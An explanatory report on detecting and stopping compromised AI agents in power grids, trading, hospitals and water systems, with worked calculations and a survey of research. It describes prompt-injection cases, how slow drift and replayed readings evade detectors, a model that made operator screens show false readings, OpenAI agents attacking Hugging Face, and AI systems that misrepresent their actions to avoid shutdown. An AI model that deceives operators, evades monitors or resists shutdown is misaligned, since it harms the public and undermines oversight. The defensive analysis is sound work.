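A grid's frequency, which is 60 Hz in North America and 50 Hz in Europe, reflects the moment-to-moment balance between supply and demand. When a power station fails, customers draw more energy than the remaining stations put in, so the generators still running begin to slow and the frequency falls.

The spinning generators provide a small reserve. Engineers describe its size with the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the energy in the spinning machines could supply the grid's full output. With an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the initial change in frequency after a loss is

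rate of fall = share of generation lost × 60 Hz ÷ (2 × 4 seconds)

Losing 2% of generation therefore lowers the frequency by about 0.15 Hz a second. Without any automatic response, it would reach 59.5 Hz after 3.3 seconds. Near that frequency, many North American grids begin to disconnect some customers automatically to keep the rest supplied.

No operator could diagnose a fault and respond in 3.3 seconds, so the first defence has to be automatic. Generators with spare capacity raise their output within seconds, and batteries can respond faster. In practice, the frequency usually stops falling well before 59.5 Hz after a 2% loss. The frequency falls faster on a grid with less inertia. With an inertia constant of 2 seconds, it would reach 59.5 Hz in 1.7 seconds, which is one reason grids with many solar panels rely on fast batteries.

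The size of the loss relative to the grid's total output also matters. Losing 2% of generation means losing 2,000 MW, or about two large nuclear reactors, on a grid producing 100,000 MW, but only a single 2 MW generator on an island producing 100 MW. An agent with authority over one modest power station could threaten the island's supply but would hardly affect the large grid.

Losing one small power plant can matter little to a national grid, as a British case shows. In July 2026 a cyber attack shut down a plant for four days, according to Telegraph sources cited in Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). The energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed an incident at a small generator but didn't name it. ITPro's *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant* describes the site as a small gas generator. A government source quoted in Business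 Today's *Landmark hit* called it "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity".

If the plant produced 10 MW on a grid supplying 30,000 MW, its loss would have lowered the frequency by about 0.002 Hz in the first second, and other plants would have replaced the missing power almost unnoticed. The owner lost four days of output without any effect on customers. In Braham, the city asked residents to save water during a much shorter outage because the town depended on a single plant.

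Attackers can make up for the small size of such sites by hitting many at once. Zhou and colleagues mention that CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber incident team, reported destructive activity against computers and industrial devices in the energy sector on 29 December 2025. The targets included more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The attack cut communication between the farms and the local grid operator, but the farms kept generating power and the plant kept supplying heat.

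That outcome fits the distinction between access and harm. The attackers had enough access to wreck industrial devices, but a wind turbine can keep turning without instructions from the grid operator. If the farms had stopped, the effect on the grid might have been much greater. With invented sizes, thirty farms of 20 MW each would produce 600 MW, which is 2.4% of the supply on a 25,000 MW grid and slightly more than the loss in the calculation above. Other power stations would still have responded to the loss.

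### Line ratings, relays and cascades

Even a grid with enough generation can fail if too much of the power flows through one line. A line that carries more power than its rating allows overheats, stretches and sags, and may touch a tree. This usually takes minutes, so operators have longer to react than they do after a large loss of generation.

A protective relay measures current, voltage or frequency and opens a circuit breaker when the reading passes a set limit. It can disconnect a short circuit within a fraction of a second. Some relays also block dangerous commands. One type prevents anyone from connecting a generator that is out of step with the grid, because doing so could wreck the generator's shaft.

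But most relays protect equipment by disconnecting it, and the power then has to take another route. Suppose three identical lines bring 300 MW to a city. Each carries 100 MW and is rated for 130 MW.

1. A compromised agent opens one line. The other two now carry 150 MW each, or 15% more than their rating.
2. After some minutes, a relay disconnects one of them to protect it from the overload.
3. The last line has to carry all 300 MW, and its relay disconnects it almost at once.

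The city loses all its power, although the agent disconnected only one line and no wire is damaged. Engineers call this a cascade. A much larger cascade in August 2003 began when power lines in Ohio touched trees, and it left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without electricity.

Operators could stop the sequence in the example at step 1 by disconnecting 40 MW of demand. The two remaining lines would then carry 130 MW each, exactly their rating, and most of the city would keep its power. Quickly cutting off some customers can be the least harmful option, so it is hard to write a simple rule against doing so.

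Grid operators try to prevent this by running the system so that it can survive the loss of any one part. Here they would limit the flow to 260 MW, so that if one line failed, the other two would carry 130 MW each. This works against storms and ordinary breakdowns, which rarely remove two lines together. But a compromised agent can disconnect two lines at once, leaving the third to carry all 260 MW.

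Relays therefore protect only partly against a hijacked agent. They usually prevent burnt-out transformers and wrecked generators, which can take a long time to replace, but they may do so by blacking out customers. They also can't determine whether a command to open a healthy line is sensible, and if the agent can change the relays' settings, the equipment is at risk too.

### Checking a grid command before releasing it

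One response is to test each command on a model of the grid before it reaches any equipment. Most research prototypes do not do this. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) lists four language-model agents for power grids. Three have no explicit check on physical consequences, and the fourth uses a test environment simulated by a language model. Academic trading agents have the same weakness.

Rafy gives the example of a work order that someone has tampered with. It tells an agent to open a heavily loaded line in order to clear a fault code. The command is valid, and nothing about its format looks wrong, but carrying it out could overload another line or cut off part of the grid. His system works as follows:

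1. The agent proposes one command from a short list, such as changing a generator's output, opening a line or disconnecting some customers.
2. Ordinary software applies the command to a copy of the grid's current state and calculates how the power would flow.
3. It checks whether any line would exceed its rating, any generator would exceed its limits, part of the grid would be cut off, or too many customers would lose power.
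4. If the result passes every check, the software releases the command. Otherwise it blocks the command and refers it to a person or another approved controller.

This check tests only a command's effect, so the wording of an attack makes no difference. It would refuse a dangerous command whether an attacker's message had fooled the agent or the agent had made a mistake.

Rafy tested the idea on a standard model grid with five generators and 20 lines. He ran 500 trials with a simulated attack and 500 without, and compared four policies.

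| Policy | Unsafe commands released in 500 attacked trials |
|---|---|
| Release everything | 421 |
| Check only the command's format | 421 |
| Block suspicious phrases in the text | 210 |
| Check the command with TwinGridShield | 0 |

Rafy used a program, not a language model, to choose commands at random, and set it to choose an unsafe one 84% of the time under attack. The 421 unsafe commands, a rate of 84.2%, reflect that setting and don't show how easily an attacker could fool a language model. The text filter's score also partly reflects how the test was set up, because the filter looked for four phrases that two of the four simulated types of attack contained.

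The zero is also less impressive than it looks, because Rafy used the same model of the grid to decide which commands were unsafe and to block them. The two sets of decisions could hardly disagree. Rafy himself says this part of the test shows that the software follows its own rules. The test also assumes that every command goes through the check, but an agent with a second route to the equipment, such as an engineer's login, could avoid it.

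Testing what happens when the model is wrong is more useful. Rafy changed the simulated grid but not the check, then counted how many truly unsafe commands got through.

| Error in the model | 5% error | 10% error | 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' demand differs from the readings by up to this much | 1.94% | 4.02% | 5.63% |
| Real line ratings are this much lower than the model's | 10.24% | 16.85% | 30.09% |

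Errors in demand matter less because some readings are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel out. Ratings that are all too high bias every decision in the same direction. If the model rates a line at 100 MW but the line can carry only 80 MW, the check will approve a command that puts 95 MW on the line and overloads it by 19%.

A power line's rating can be wrong even without an attacker. A line can safely carry less current on a hot, still day than on a cold, windy one, so a fixed rating may be too high on the afternoons when air conditioning raises demand. An attacker who could alter the stored ratings could cause the same error deliberately.

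The obvious remedy is a safety margin. If the software treats every line as 20% weaker than its listed rating, it will block the 95 MW command. But it will also block a harmless command that puts 90 MW on a line whose listed rating of 100 MW is correct. Rafy saw no safe commands blocked in his tests, but he expects that margins would block some.

Blocking a safe command can cause harm. In the example of the three lines, somebody needed to cut off 40 MW of demand within minutes to save the rest of the city. A check with a strict limit on disconnecting customers might block that command and send it to an operator, who would have to decide quickly whether the agent was compromised or right. The agent's owner has to choose the margin and the limits before an emergency, without knowing whether blocking a safe command or allowing a dangerous one will do more harm.

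Rafy's model also leaves out voltage, cascades and sequences of commands. Leaving out sequences matters when an outsider controls the agent, because an attacker can work slowly. Each command might keep every line just within its rating while using up spare capacity that the grid needs to withstand the next breakdown. The software would approve every command, and the grid would black out later, when an ordinary storm brought down a line.

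## Detection: what reveals the compromise, and how soon

The people responsible for a compromised agent have to find out three things: that something is wrong, that the agent caused it, and that an outsider was controlling the agent. Weeks can pass between these discoveries. If the staff of a waterworks know only that a pump has stopped, they will restart it and leave the agent connected. If they know that the agent stopped the pump, they can disconnect the agent. But unless they also learn that somebody planted an instruction in the agent's notes, they may reconnect it with the instruction still there.

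OpenAI had this difficulty in 2026, when its agents attacked other companies' systems during training. This was not a compromise, because no outsider controlled the agents, but OpenAI still had to work out what had happened. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the events from a company presentation. On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage, which alerted OpenAI to a problem. OpenAI learned that its agents were behind that month's attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, only when it asked the site to cancel some credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them.

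Even then, OpenAI had not found everything. In September, an independent researcher discovered that the agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI had disclosed part of this activity in August. The probing preceded the outage by 52 days and the researcher's discovery by about four months.

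| | Trading | Medicine | Water and power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something is wrong | Often clear within minutes | Hard to notice among ordinary complications | Clear within minutes or hours, if the readings are true |
| The agent caused it | The orders carry its credentials | Unclear when a doctor signed the order | Hard to tell from a breakdown |
| An outsider controlled the agent | Hard to tell from a bad bet | Depends on finding the planted text | Depends on tracing the command |

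### Trading: a clear loss with an unclear cause

The owner of a trading agent can check the agent's records against the separate record of cash and holdings kept by the broker or the blockchain. This is called reconciliation. If the agent's notes show 300 shares and the broker's records show none, something is wrong. Software can make this comparison every few minutes.

The cause can stay in doubt much longer, as it did after the second theft at Bankr. Reconciliation also can't identify a trade that the agent should not have made, because both sets of records will show it. Wang and Saxena found that an uncompromised agent may sell everything in response to a fake headline. An owner whose agent has sold at the bottom of the market therefore can't tell from the trade alone whether it followed a planted order, acted on false information or made a poor decision.

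A pattern of losses is better evidence than a single trade, but it takes time to emerge. Suppose an honest agent breaks even on average, and its account typically moves up or down by 2% a day. If an attacker makes it lose money slowly, the number of days the owner needs to notice is roughly

days = 6.2 × (typical daily movement ÷ average daily loss)²

The 6.2 comes from a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real loss 80% of the time. If the attacker takes 2% of the account a day, the owner needs about six trading days to detect the loss, and loses 12% of the money in that time. If the attacker takes 0.2% a day, the owner needs about 620 trading days, or two and a half years, and loses about 70% of the account.

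The owner can do much better by comparing each trade with the market price at that moment. An agent that keeps paying 0.2% more than other buyers will stand out within days, because the comparison removes the market's own movements. This doesn't help if the attacker makes the agent buy bad stocks at fair prices.

### Medicine: how many cases it takes to notice

A hospital has no outside record of how a patient would have done on the right drug. Patients are already ill, and some harm appears only weeks after treatment. Staff can still compare rates. Suppose senior doctors review a clinical agent's recommendations and normally find a serious error in 2% of them. An attacker then raises the rate to 3%. The number of cases the doctors must review to notice is

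n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) ÷ 0.01]² ≈ 1,400

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a one-sided test, which checks only for an increase. The 0.842 gives the test a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting an increase of this size. The square roots reflect how much the results vary by chance, and 0.01 is the increase itself. In 1,400 cases the doctors would expect 28 serious errors normally and 42 during the attack, and they would raise the alarm at about 37.

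How long this takes depends on how many cases they review each day.

| | Cases a day | Reviewed a day | Days to 1,400 reviews | Extra serious errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small clinic, every case | 20 | 20 | 70 | 14 |
| Large hospital, every case | 500 | 500 | 3 | 14 |
| Large hospital, one case in 20 | 500 | 25 | 56 | 280 |

The clinic needs 14 working weeks and the hospital three days, but each has the same 14 extra errors if it reviews every case. Few hospitals could spare doctors to review 500 cases a day, so the last row is probably the most realistic. Several clinics with the same faulty agent could reach 1,400 sooner by pooling their reports.

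These times are optimistic because they assume that the doctors know the normal rate exactly and recognise every error they review. If the harm takes a month to appear, the hospital's three days become 33. The calculation also assumes that the doctors run the test only once, at the end. If they ran it every week, they would get more false alarms unless they set a stricter threshold.

An attacker who harms fewer patients is much harder to detect. If the rate of serious errors rises only from 2% to 2.1%, doctors need to review about 123,000 cases to detect the change, which takes eight months at a hospital that reviews all 500 of its daily cases. By then the attack has caused about 123 extra errors.

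The false guideline on enoxaparin, a drug for blood clots, would affect even fewer people, because it endangers only those with failing kidneys. Suppose the hospital treats two such patients a week, and the full dose raises their risk of a serious bleed from 10% to 40%. That adds about one bleed every 12 days, among some 6,000 cases. A doctor who watched only this group would need to see 13 patients to notice, which would take about six and a half weeks. But someone would have to choose the group in advance. If the hospital instead watched 200 such groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it could expect up to ten false alarms every time it checked.

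An attack aimed at one patient will not show up in any error rate. Somebody would have to examine that patient's treatment and ask why the dose was so high.

### Whether doctors notice wrong advice

Reviewers may miss errors because they have seen the AI's answer. The tendency to accept a computer's advice despite evidence against it is called automation bias, and recent trials have measured it with language models.

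*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases between June and August 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The scores appear to cover all six cases, so the loss on the three with flawed advice was probably about twice as large.

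The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a larger effect. 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An attacker wouldn't need to establish trust this way if the agent had already given good advice for months.

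*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of many studies, reports that clinicians agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with correct ones, and that experts were harder to mislead. Wrong advice also tended to make clinicians less confident in their decisions, which might prompt some of them to ask a colleague. But in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians' confidence did not track whether the AI was right, although they diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when it was right and 40% when it was wrong.

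If reviewers miss half of all serious errors because they have seen the agent's reasoning, they will record error rates of 1% and 1.5% instead of 2% and 3%. They would then need about 2,800 cases to notice the attack, instead of 1,400. Having reviewers decide on a treatment before they see the agent's advice should reduce this problem, though it adds work to each case.

Warnings help somewhat. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors used advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw a general accuracy figure for ChatGPT and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three models from different developers. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, although the true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The researchers had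 altered only the advice. If an attacker had altered a guideline that all the models read, the traffic light might well have been green for wrong advice.

### Detectors for injected text

A hospital can search for text that an attacker planted instead of waiting for harm to patients. If staff find a note in a patient's record telling an AI system to ignore its instructions, they know at once that somebody has attacked the agent.

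Sakib and colleagues tested three such detectors on medical exam questions. PromptGuard 2 and DataSentinel flag the whole record, and the medical system then gives no answer. PromptArmor finds and removes the suspicious passage. Between 10% and 37% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the detector and the medical system.

PromptArmor flagged nothing in two further sets of misleading medical texts, which contain no commands, so it would probably miss a false dosing guideline too. Blocking the whole record also lets attackers deprive a doctor of the assistant's advice by planting a crude command in a patient's file.

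Sakib and colleagues' own defence, which checks clinical judgements against the patient's findings, does better. When a system had followed a planted passage, the defence identified and rejected the passage in about four cases out of five. It also removed something from about 1% of the records with no planted text. These removals changed only 0.2% of correct answers in the tests, but they would make the defence a poor alarm. If a hospital group processed 10,000 records a day and an attacker had altered one, staff would have about 100 flagged records to check, and at most one would contain the attack.

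### Physics-based detection in water and power

A waterworks can check its readings against simple physical rules, which a hospital can't do. If a pump adds 100 cubic metres an hour to a tank and customers draw 80, the tank must gain 20. A physics-based detector uses rules like this to predict the next reading, then measures how far the actual reading is from the prediction.

One gap means little, since sensors are never exact. Many detectors therefore add the gaps up. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) uses a common method known as CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

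new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + gap − allowance)

The allowance is slightly larger than the normal gap, so the total stays near zero in ordinary operation. When the total passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and resets the total to zero.

Suppose the allowance is 1 cm a minute and the threshold is 10 cm. If an attacker makes the displayed water level drift from the real one by 3 cm a minute, then, ignoring ordinary sensor noise, the total grows by 2 cm a minute and passes the threshold in the sixth minute. But if the display drifts by only 0.9 cm a minute, the total stays at zero, and after an hour the display is wrong by 54 cm. A smaller allowance or a lower threshold would catch more of these slow attacks but also raise more false alarms.

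An alarm of this kind shows that something is wrong, but a leak or a stuck valve can also set it off. In Clayton County, the utility knew at once that its pump station had failed, but only later suspected that the failure was not an accident. Homaei, Tarif and colleagues (2025) try to narrow down the cause automatically. In *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security in Water Systems*, they report that their software identified the root cause correctly in 78.4% of cases on test data. Even when the valve that moved has been identified, it is harder to find out who moved it.

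### False alarms on test plants

Much of the evidence comes from SWaT, a room-sized water-treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) describes the plant's standard dataset, which covers 51 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves) over 11 days. The plant ran normally for seven days, and researchers launched 36 attacks during the other four.

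*Time Constant* (2024) tested a CUSUM detector on the live plant, based on how long devices take to change state. The detector caught at least 80% of attacks of four types and a smaller share of the other types.

The false-alarm rate matters just as much, because operators stop responding to an alarm that is usually wrong. A detector that checks the plant every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. Blakely (2026) calculates in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* that a false-alarm rate of 1% then means about 29 false alarms a day, and 0.1% means about three.

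Keeping to such a rate is difficult because plants change. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of score to five detectors on the SWaT recording and set each threshold so that about 1% of normal training readings would exceed it. On later normal readings, one detector flagged 1.3% and the other four flagged between 78% and 80%. At one check every 30 seconds, each of those four would raise about 2,300 false alarms a day.

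Operators can let the detector adapt by moving its threshold as recent readings change or by regularly re-estimating what is normal. Shi and colleagues tried both methods on two of the four failing detectors, NSIBF and GDN. The daily figures below assume a check every 30 seconds.

| Detector and change | Normal readings flagged | False alarms a day | Attack readings caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSIBF, moving threshold | 3.3% | 95 | 71.1% |
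| NSIBF, normal re-estimated | 4.7% | 135 | 40.2% |
| GDN, moving threshold | 10.4% | 300 | 16.4% |
| GDN, normal re-estimated | 1.3% | 37 | 35.1% |

The adapted detectors are far better than ones that raise an alarm all day, but all of them still raise more than three false alarms. Adapting also risks teaching a detector to treat an attack as normal. These detectors learned from the previous 12 hours of readings, so they partly absorbed a ten-hour attack in the recording into their estimate of normal operation. A patient attacker could exploit this.

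These percentages count individual readings. An hour-long attack contains 120 readings at this pace, so a detector that flags only 16% of them would still raise about 19 alarms. Operators would have difficulty telling those 19 from the 300 false alarms the same detector raises in a day.

Detectors that work on a simulator may also fail on a real plant. Blakely applied similar disturbances to recordings from a simulated chemical process and from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the better of two neural-network detectors flagged at least 89% of the disturbed readings for two of the seven disturbances on the simulator. On the real loop, neither detector flagged more than 12% of the disturbed readings for any of the nine disturbances. Older statistical methods did much better there, with at least one flagging essentially every disturbed reading for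 seven of the nine. These results may not apply to waterworks, and Blakely's comparison can't separate the effect of simulation from the differences between the two processes.

### When the readings themselves are false

One of Blakely's disturbances replaced live readings with genuine ones recorded earlier. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate, every family of detectors scored 0.00 on this disturbance in both the simulator and the real plant. The replayed readings looked normal because they came from normal operation.

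Stuxnet, a non-AI computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged the centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It changed their speed while showing false, normal readings on the operators' screens. The staff could see that centrifuges were breaking, but centrifuges also break for ordinary reasons, and the staff saw nothing on their screens to make them suspect the control system. Researchers outside the plant found the cause by examining the worm itself.

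AI may make this kind of deception easier. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that sells security services, tested current models against a laboratory copy of a factory's control system. One model displayed a false full-screen image in the control room. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that the model also found it could send real commands to the controllers and, at the same time, "make the operator screens lie". The models had to wait for human approval before any physical action. A compromised agent that summarises alarms for operators could mislead them more easily by leaving an alarm out.

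Operators can detect false readings by checking them against a measurement that the attacker can't reach. At a waterworks, this might be a tank gauge read by eye or the pump's electricity meter. If the screen shows the pump running but the meter shows no consumption, the screen is wrong. Staff can also slow a pump slightly without warning and see whether the readings change, since readings replayed from an earlier recording won't.

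A grid offers more of these checks. Its frequency is almost the same everywhere, so a cheap instrument plugged into a wall socket can expose a false frequency reading. The power flowing into a junction must also equal the power flowing out. If meters show three lines each delivering 100 MW to a substation but only 260 MW leaving it, at least one reading is wrong, because little power is lost as heat. An attacker could hide the difference only by altering several readings consistently, which requires access to more of the system.

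### What better logs can add

Better logs seem likely to help with many of these problems. If an agent's owner recorded everything the agent read, decided and did, it should be easy to see when something went wrong.

A complete log helps once somebody is suspicious. In the enoxaparin case, it would contain the guideline text the assistant retrieved, so staff who doubted the guideline could list every patient it had affected. If the guideline library also recorded its edits, staff could find the account that added the false update. This assumes the attacker has not altered or deleted the records.

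A signed order that follows the hospital's guideline looks correct, so nothing in the log stands out until someone is suspicious. A trading agent's log may show that it sold because of a headline about fraud, but the owner needs a second source to check whether the headline was true.

Somebody also has to read the log and act on it, as nobody did with Knight Capital's 97 emails.

Logs are more useful when they record something to compare the agent's output with. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review of AI for examining thyroid lumps, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Suppose a clinic does this for 200 patients, and later tests show that the doctors' first decisions were right for 160 of them. After seeing the AI's advice, the doctors correct 10 of their mistakes but change 14 right decisions to wrong ones,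 leaving 156 right. A log of final decisions alone would show 78% accuracy, which might seem normal for difficult cases. If the log also includes the first decisions, the clinic can see that the advice led to more errors than it corrected, and can look for a common cause of the 14 new errors. The clinic still has to wait for the later tests to learn which decisions were right.

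## Stopping the agent without causing more harm

Switching off an agent that staff suspect is compromised doesn't undo what it has already done. A trading desk still owns whatever the agent bought, and a pump may stay at a setting that suited last night's demand. If the agent wasn't compromised, switching it off caused any harm that followed.

### When to stop

Let p be the probability that the agent is compromised, c the cost of running on the fallback, and h the harm that stopping would avert if the agent is compromised. Both c and h refer to the same period, such as the next hour. Stopping costs c whether or not the suspicion is right. Leaving the agent on costs an extra h only if the suspicion is right, or p × h on average. Staff should therefore stop the agent when p × h is greater than c, which means when

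p > c/h

Only harm that stopping the agent can still prevent belongs in h, so money already stolen doesn't count. Any harm the fallback causes belongs in c. The values in this table are invented.

| | c | h | Stop if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading desk, next hour | $2,000 in missed trades | $200,000 | 1% |
| Ward, next day | 0.02 patients harmed by delays and slips | 0.4 patients harmed | 5% |
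| Control room with ordinary automation to fall back on, next day | $1,000 in extra work | $100,000 | 1% |
| Control room with no automatic fallback, next day | $300,000 in power cuts | $1 million | 30% |

For the rule to work, c and h must be in the same unit, but that unit can be patients, so the ward doesn't have to value an injury in money. The two control rooms differ mainly in what they can fall back on when the agent is stopped. A utility that keeps its old automation working can justify stopping the agent on a much weaker suspicion.

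Staff also need some estimate of p. Suppose one agent in 10,000 is compromised on a given day, and a detector raises an alarm for 80% of compromised agents and 1% of sound ones. After an alarm,

p = (0.0001 × 0.8) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.8 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.8%

This is below every threshold in the table. If a second detector, equally accurate and using different data, also raises an alarm, p rises to 39%, which is above all of them. A quick second check is often the best response to a first alarm, but if the agent can empty an account during the check, an automatic limit has to act first.

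### Making sure that the agent has stopped

Telling the model to stop is unreliable, since an attacker may control its instructions, and it can also be slow. Wang and Saxena found that none of the 15 academic trading designs they examined describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond. They also cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures. The figure combines the two, so the share with no kill switch may be lower.

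Cancelling the agent's credentials is better, but it may not work at once. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe systems that check an agent's permissions only at start-up. Such a system might keep accepting the agent's commands after the owner withdraws permission. The owner also has to stop any other agents it started to do parts of its task. The agencies warn that some AI systems misrepresent their actions to avoid a shutdown, so the broker's or the plant's own records are better evidence that the agent has stopped than its own reply.

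### Trading: pre-trade limits and kill functions

American and European rules both require controls between trading software and the exchange. Both place this duty on firms, which limits how much the rules help a customer who runs their own agent.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or on an alternative trading system, a private venue that matches orders. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to:

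- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold
- reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates
- let only authorised people use the trading systems
- send reports of completed trades to surveillance staff immediately.

The rule applies to orders from both people and computers. The broker must keep direct control of the financial limits, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight Capital's limits failed in 2012 although the rule was already in force.

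Rule 15c3-5 doesn't require an emergency off switch. But a broker can change a customer's limit during the day, so it could stop the customer's agent by cutting that limit to zero.

Orders from a retail customer's agent normally pass through checks of this kind, but the credit limits exist mainly to protect the broker from customers who can't pay. An agent that spends only the cash in its account poses little risk to the broker, so an attacker could trade away all of that cash without breaching any limit. Many retail brokers also send their orders through another firm. The rule then applies to the firm with market access, which must limit the credit of the retail broker as a whole. Losing all of a $1,700 account would fall far below that limit. The trading cap that customers can set at Robinhood therefore protects them better than the federal rule does. The rule doesn't cover transfers out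 of a crypto wallet, such as those at Bankr, because they aren't orders on a securities market.

The European Union goes further on stopping trading algorithms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function. The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue it uses. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel one agent's orders and leave the rest. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, explains that a single decision must be enough to cancel the orders, though the firm doesn't need a single button. If a firm's own systems can't delete its orders, the venue can delete them at the firm's request under the European Commission's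 *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*.

RTS 6 also requires the system to disable a strategy automatically after it has run a preset number of times. The strategy must stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. Monitoring software must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event.

Whether RTS 6 covers a retail customer's agent is less clear. In its guidance on algorithmic trading, ESMA (2026) counts an order as algorithmic if a computer chose its price, size or timing, even if a person approves it before it goes out, so orders from an agent that asks its owner to confirm every trade would count. ESMA also says that when one firm executes an order generated by another firm's algorithm, the executing firm must comply with RTS 6. A broker executing orders from its customers' agents is in a similar position, but ESMA's example involves two firms, and the guidance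 isn't binding. The customer has no duties under RTS 6, but a broker that is subject to it must be able to cancel its clients' unexecuted orders, including those an agent placed.

### What happens to open positions

A kill function cancels unfilled orders but does not reverse completed trades, so stopping an agent halfway can leave the owner worse off than stopping it earlier or later. Suppose a trading desk's agent has bought $1 million of shares in one oil company and is about to bet against another, so that gains on the second position would largely offset losses on the first if the oil price fell. If staff halt the agent between the two trades, the desk bears the full risk of a drop. Cancelling every order on the account may also remove a stop-loss that a person placed for good reasons.

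RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading, and to have another way ready to manage the orders and positions it leaves.

A trading desk with $1 million of shares might lose $10,000 by selling them all at once, because the sale pushes the price down, but only $2,000 on average by selling over a day. If the stock typically moves 2% a day, the gradual sale also exposes the desk to a typical gain or loss of about $11,500 before it finishes. A well-funded firm might accept that risk to save $8,000 on average, but a firm that has borrowed heavily might not survive a bad day. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, halting agents worked, but automatic selling usually made the price collapse, so a kill switch shouldn't sell everything by default.

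### Medicine: holding orders and working on paper

A doctor can switch off a clinical agent and enter orders without it, but this doesn't cancel orders that doctors have already signed on its advice. A nurse will still give the 81-year-old woman with a clot her next full dose of enoxaparin when it is due.

Staff can hold such an order until a pharmacist or doctor confirms it. Holding it is also risky, because the woman still needs enoxaparin at the reduced dose, and her clot goes untreated while the order waits. Going without insulin can endanger some patients within hours. A hospital that holds every order the agent influenced therefore needs enough staff to review the urgent ones quickly.

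Holding only some orders may work better than switching the agent off. In the ward example, suppose holding orders for high-risk drugs causes a tenth as much harm as switching the agent off, and prevents three quarters of the harm a compromised agent would do. The table shows the expected number of patients harmed per 1,000 days in the same situation.

| | After one alarm (p = 0.8%) | After two alarms (p = 39%) |
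|---|---|---|
| Leave the agent on | 3.2 | 156 |
| Hold high-risk orders | 2.8 | 41 |
| Switch the agent off | 20 | 20 |

After one alarm, the hold is slightly better than doing nothing and far better than a full stop. After two alarms, the full stop is best. If the ward can use a hold, a full stop is the best choice only when p exceeds 18%. Without a hold, that threshold is 5%.

Hospitals also keep paper procedures for computer failures. Staff print each patient's drugs and allergies, or read them from a backup computer, then write orders on forms and carry them to the pharmacy. Working on paper removes the order-entry software's warnings, including the allergy warnings that work well in most hospitals, so it makes sense to switch off only the agent and keep the ordinary software, unless the attacker may have altered the patient records. Even if staff switch to paper, a list printed after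 the attack began could contain a false entry.

A hospital can run on paper records for weeks, but care is slower and less safe. In May 2024, a ransomware attack that did not involve an AI agent cut off electronic records at Ascension, a large American hospital chain, which did not finish restoring them until mid-June.

### Whether clinicians lose skill

A fallback that relies on clinicians works only if they can still do the job without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology). At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. From then on, the examination date determined whether the doctor had the software's help.

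The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after. The true drop could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

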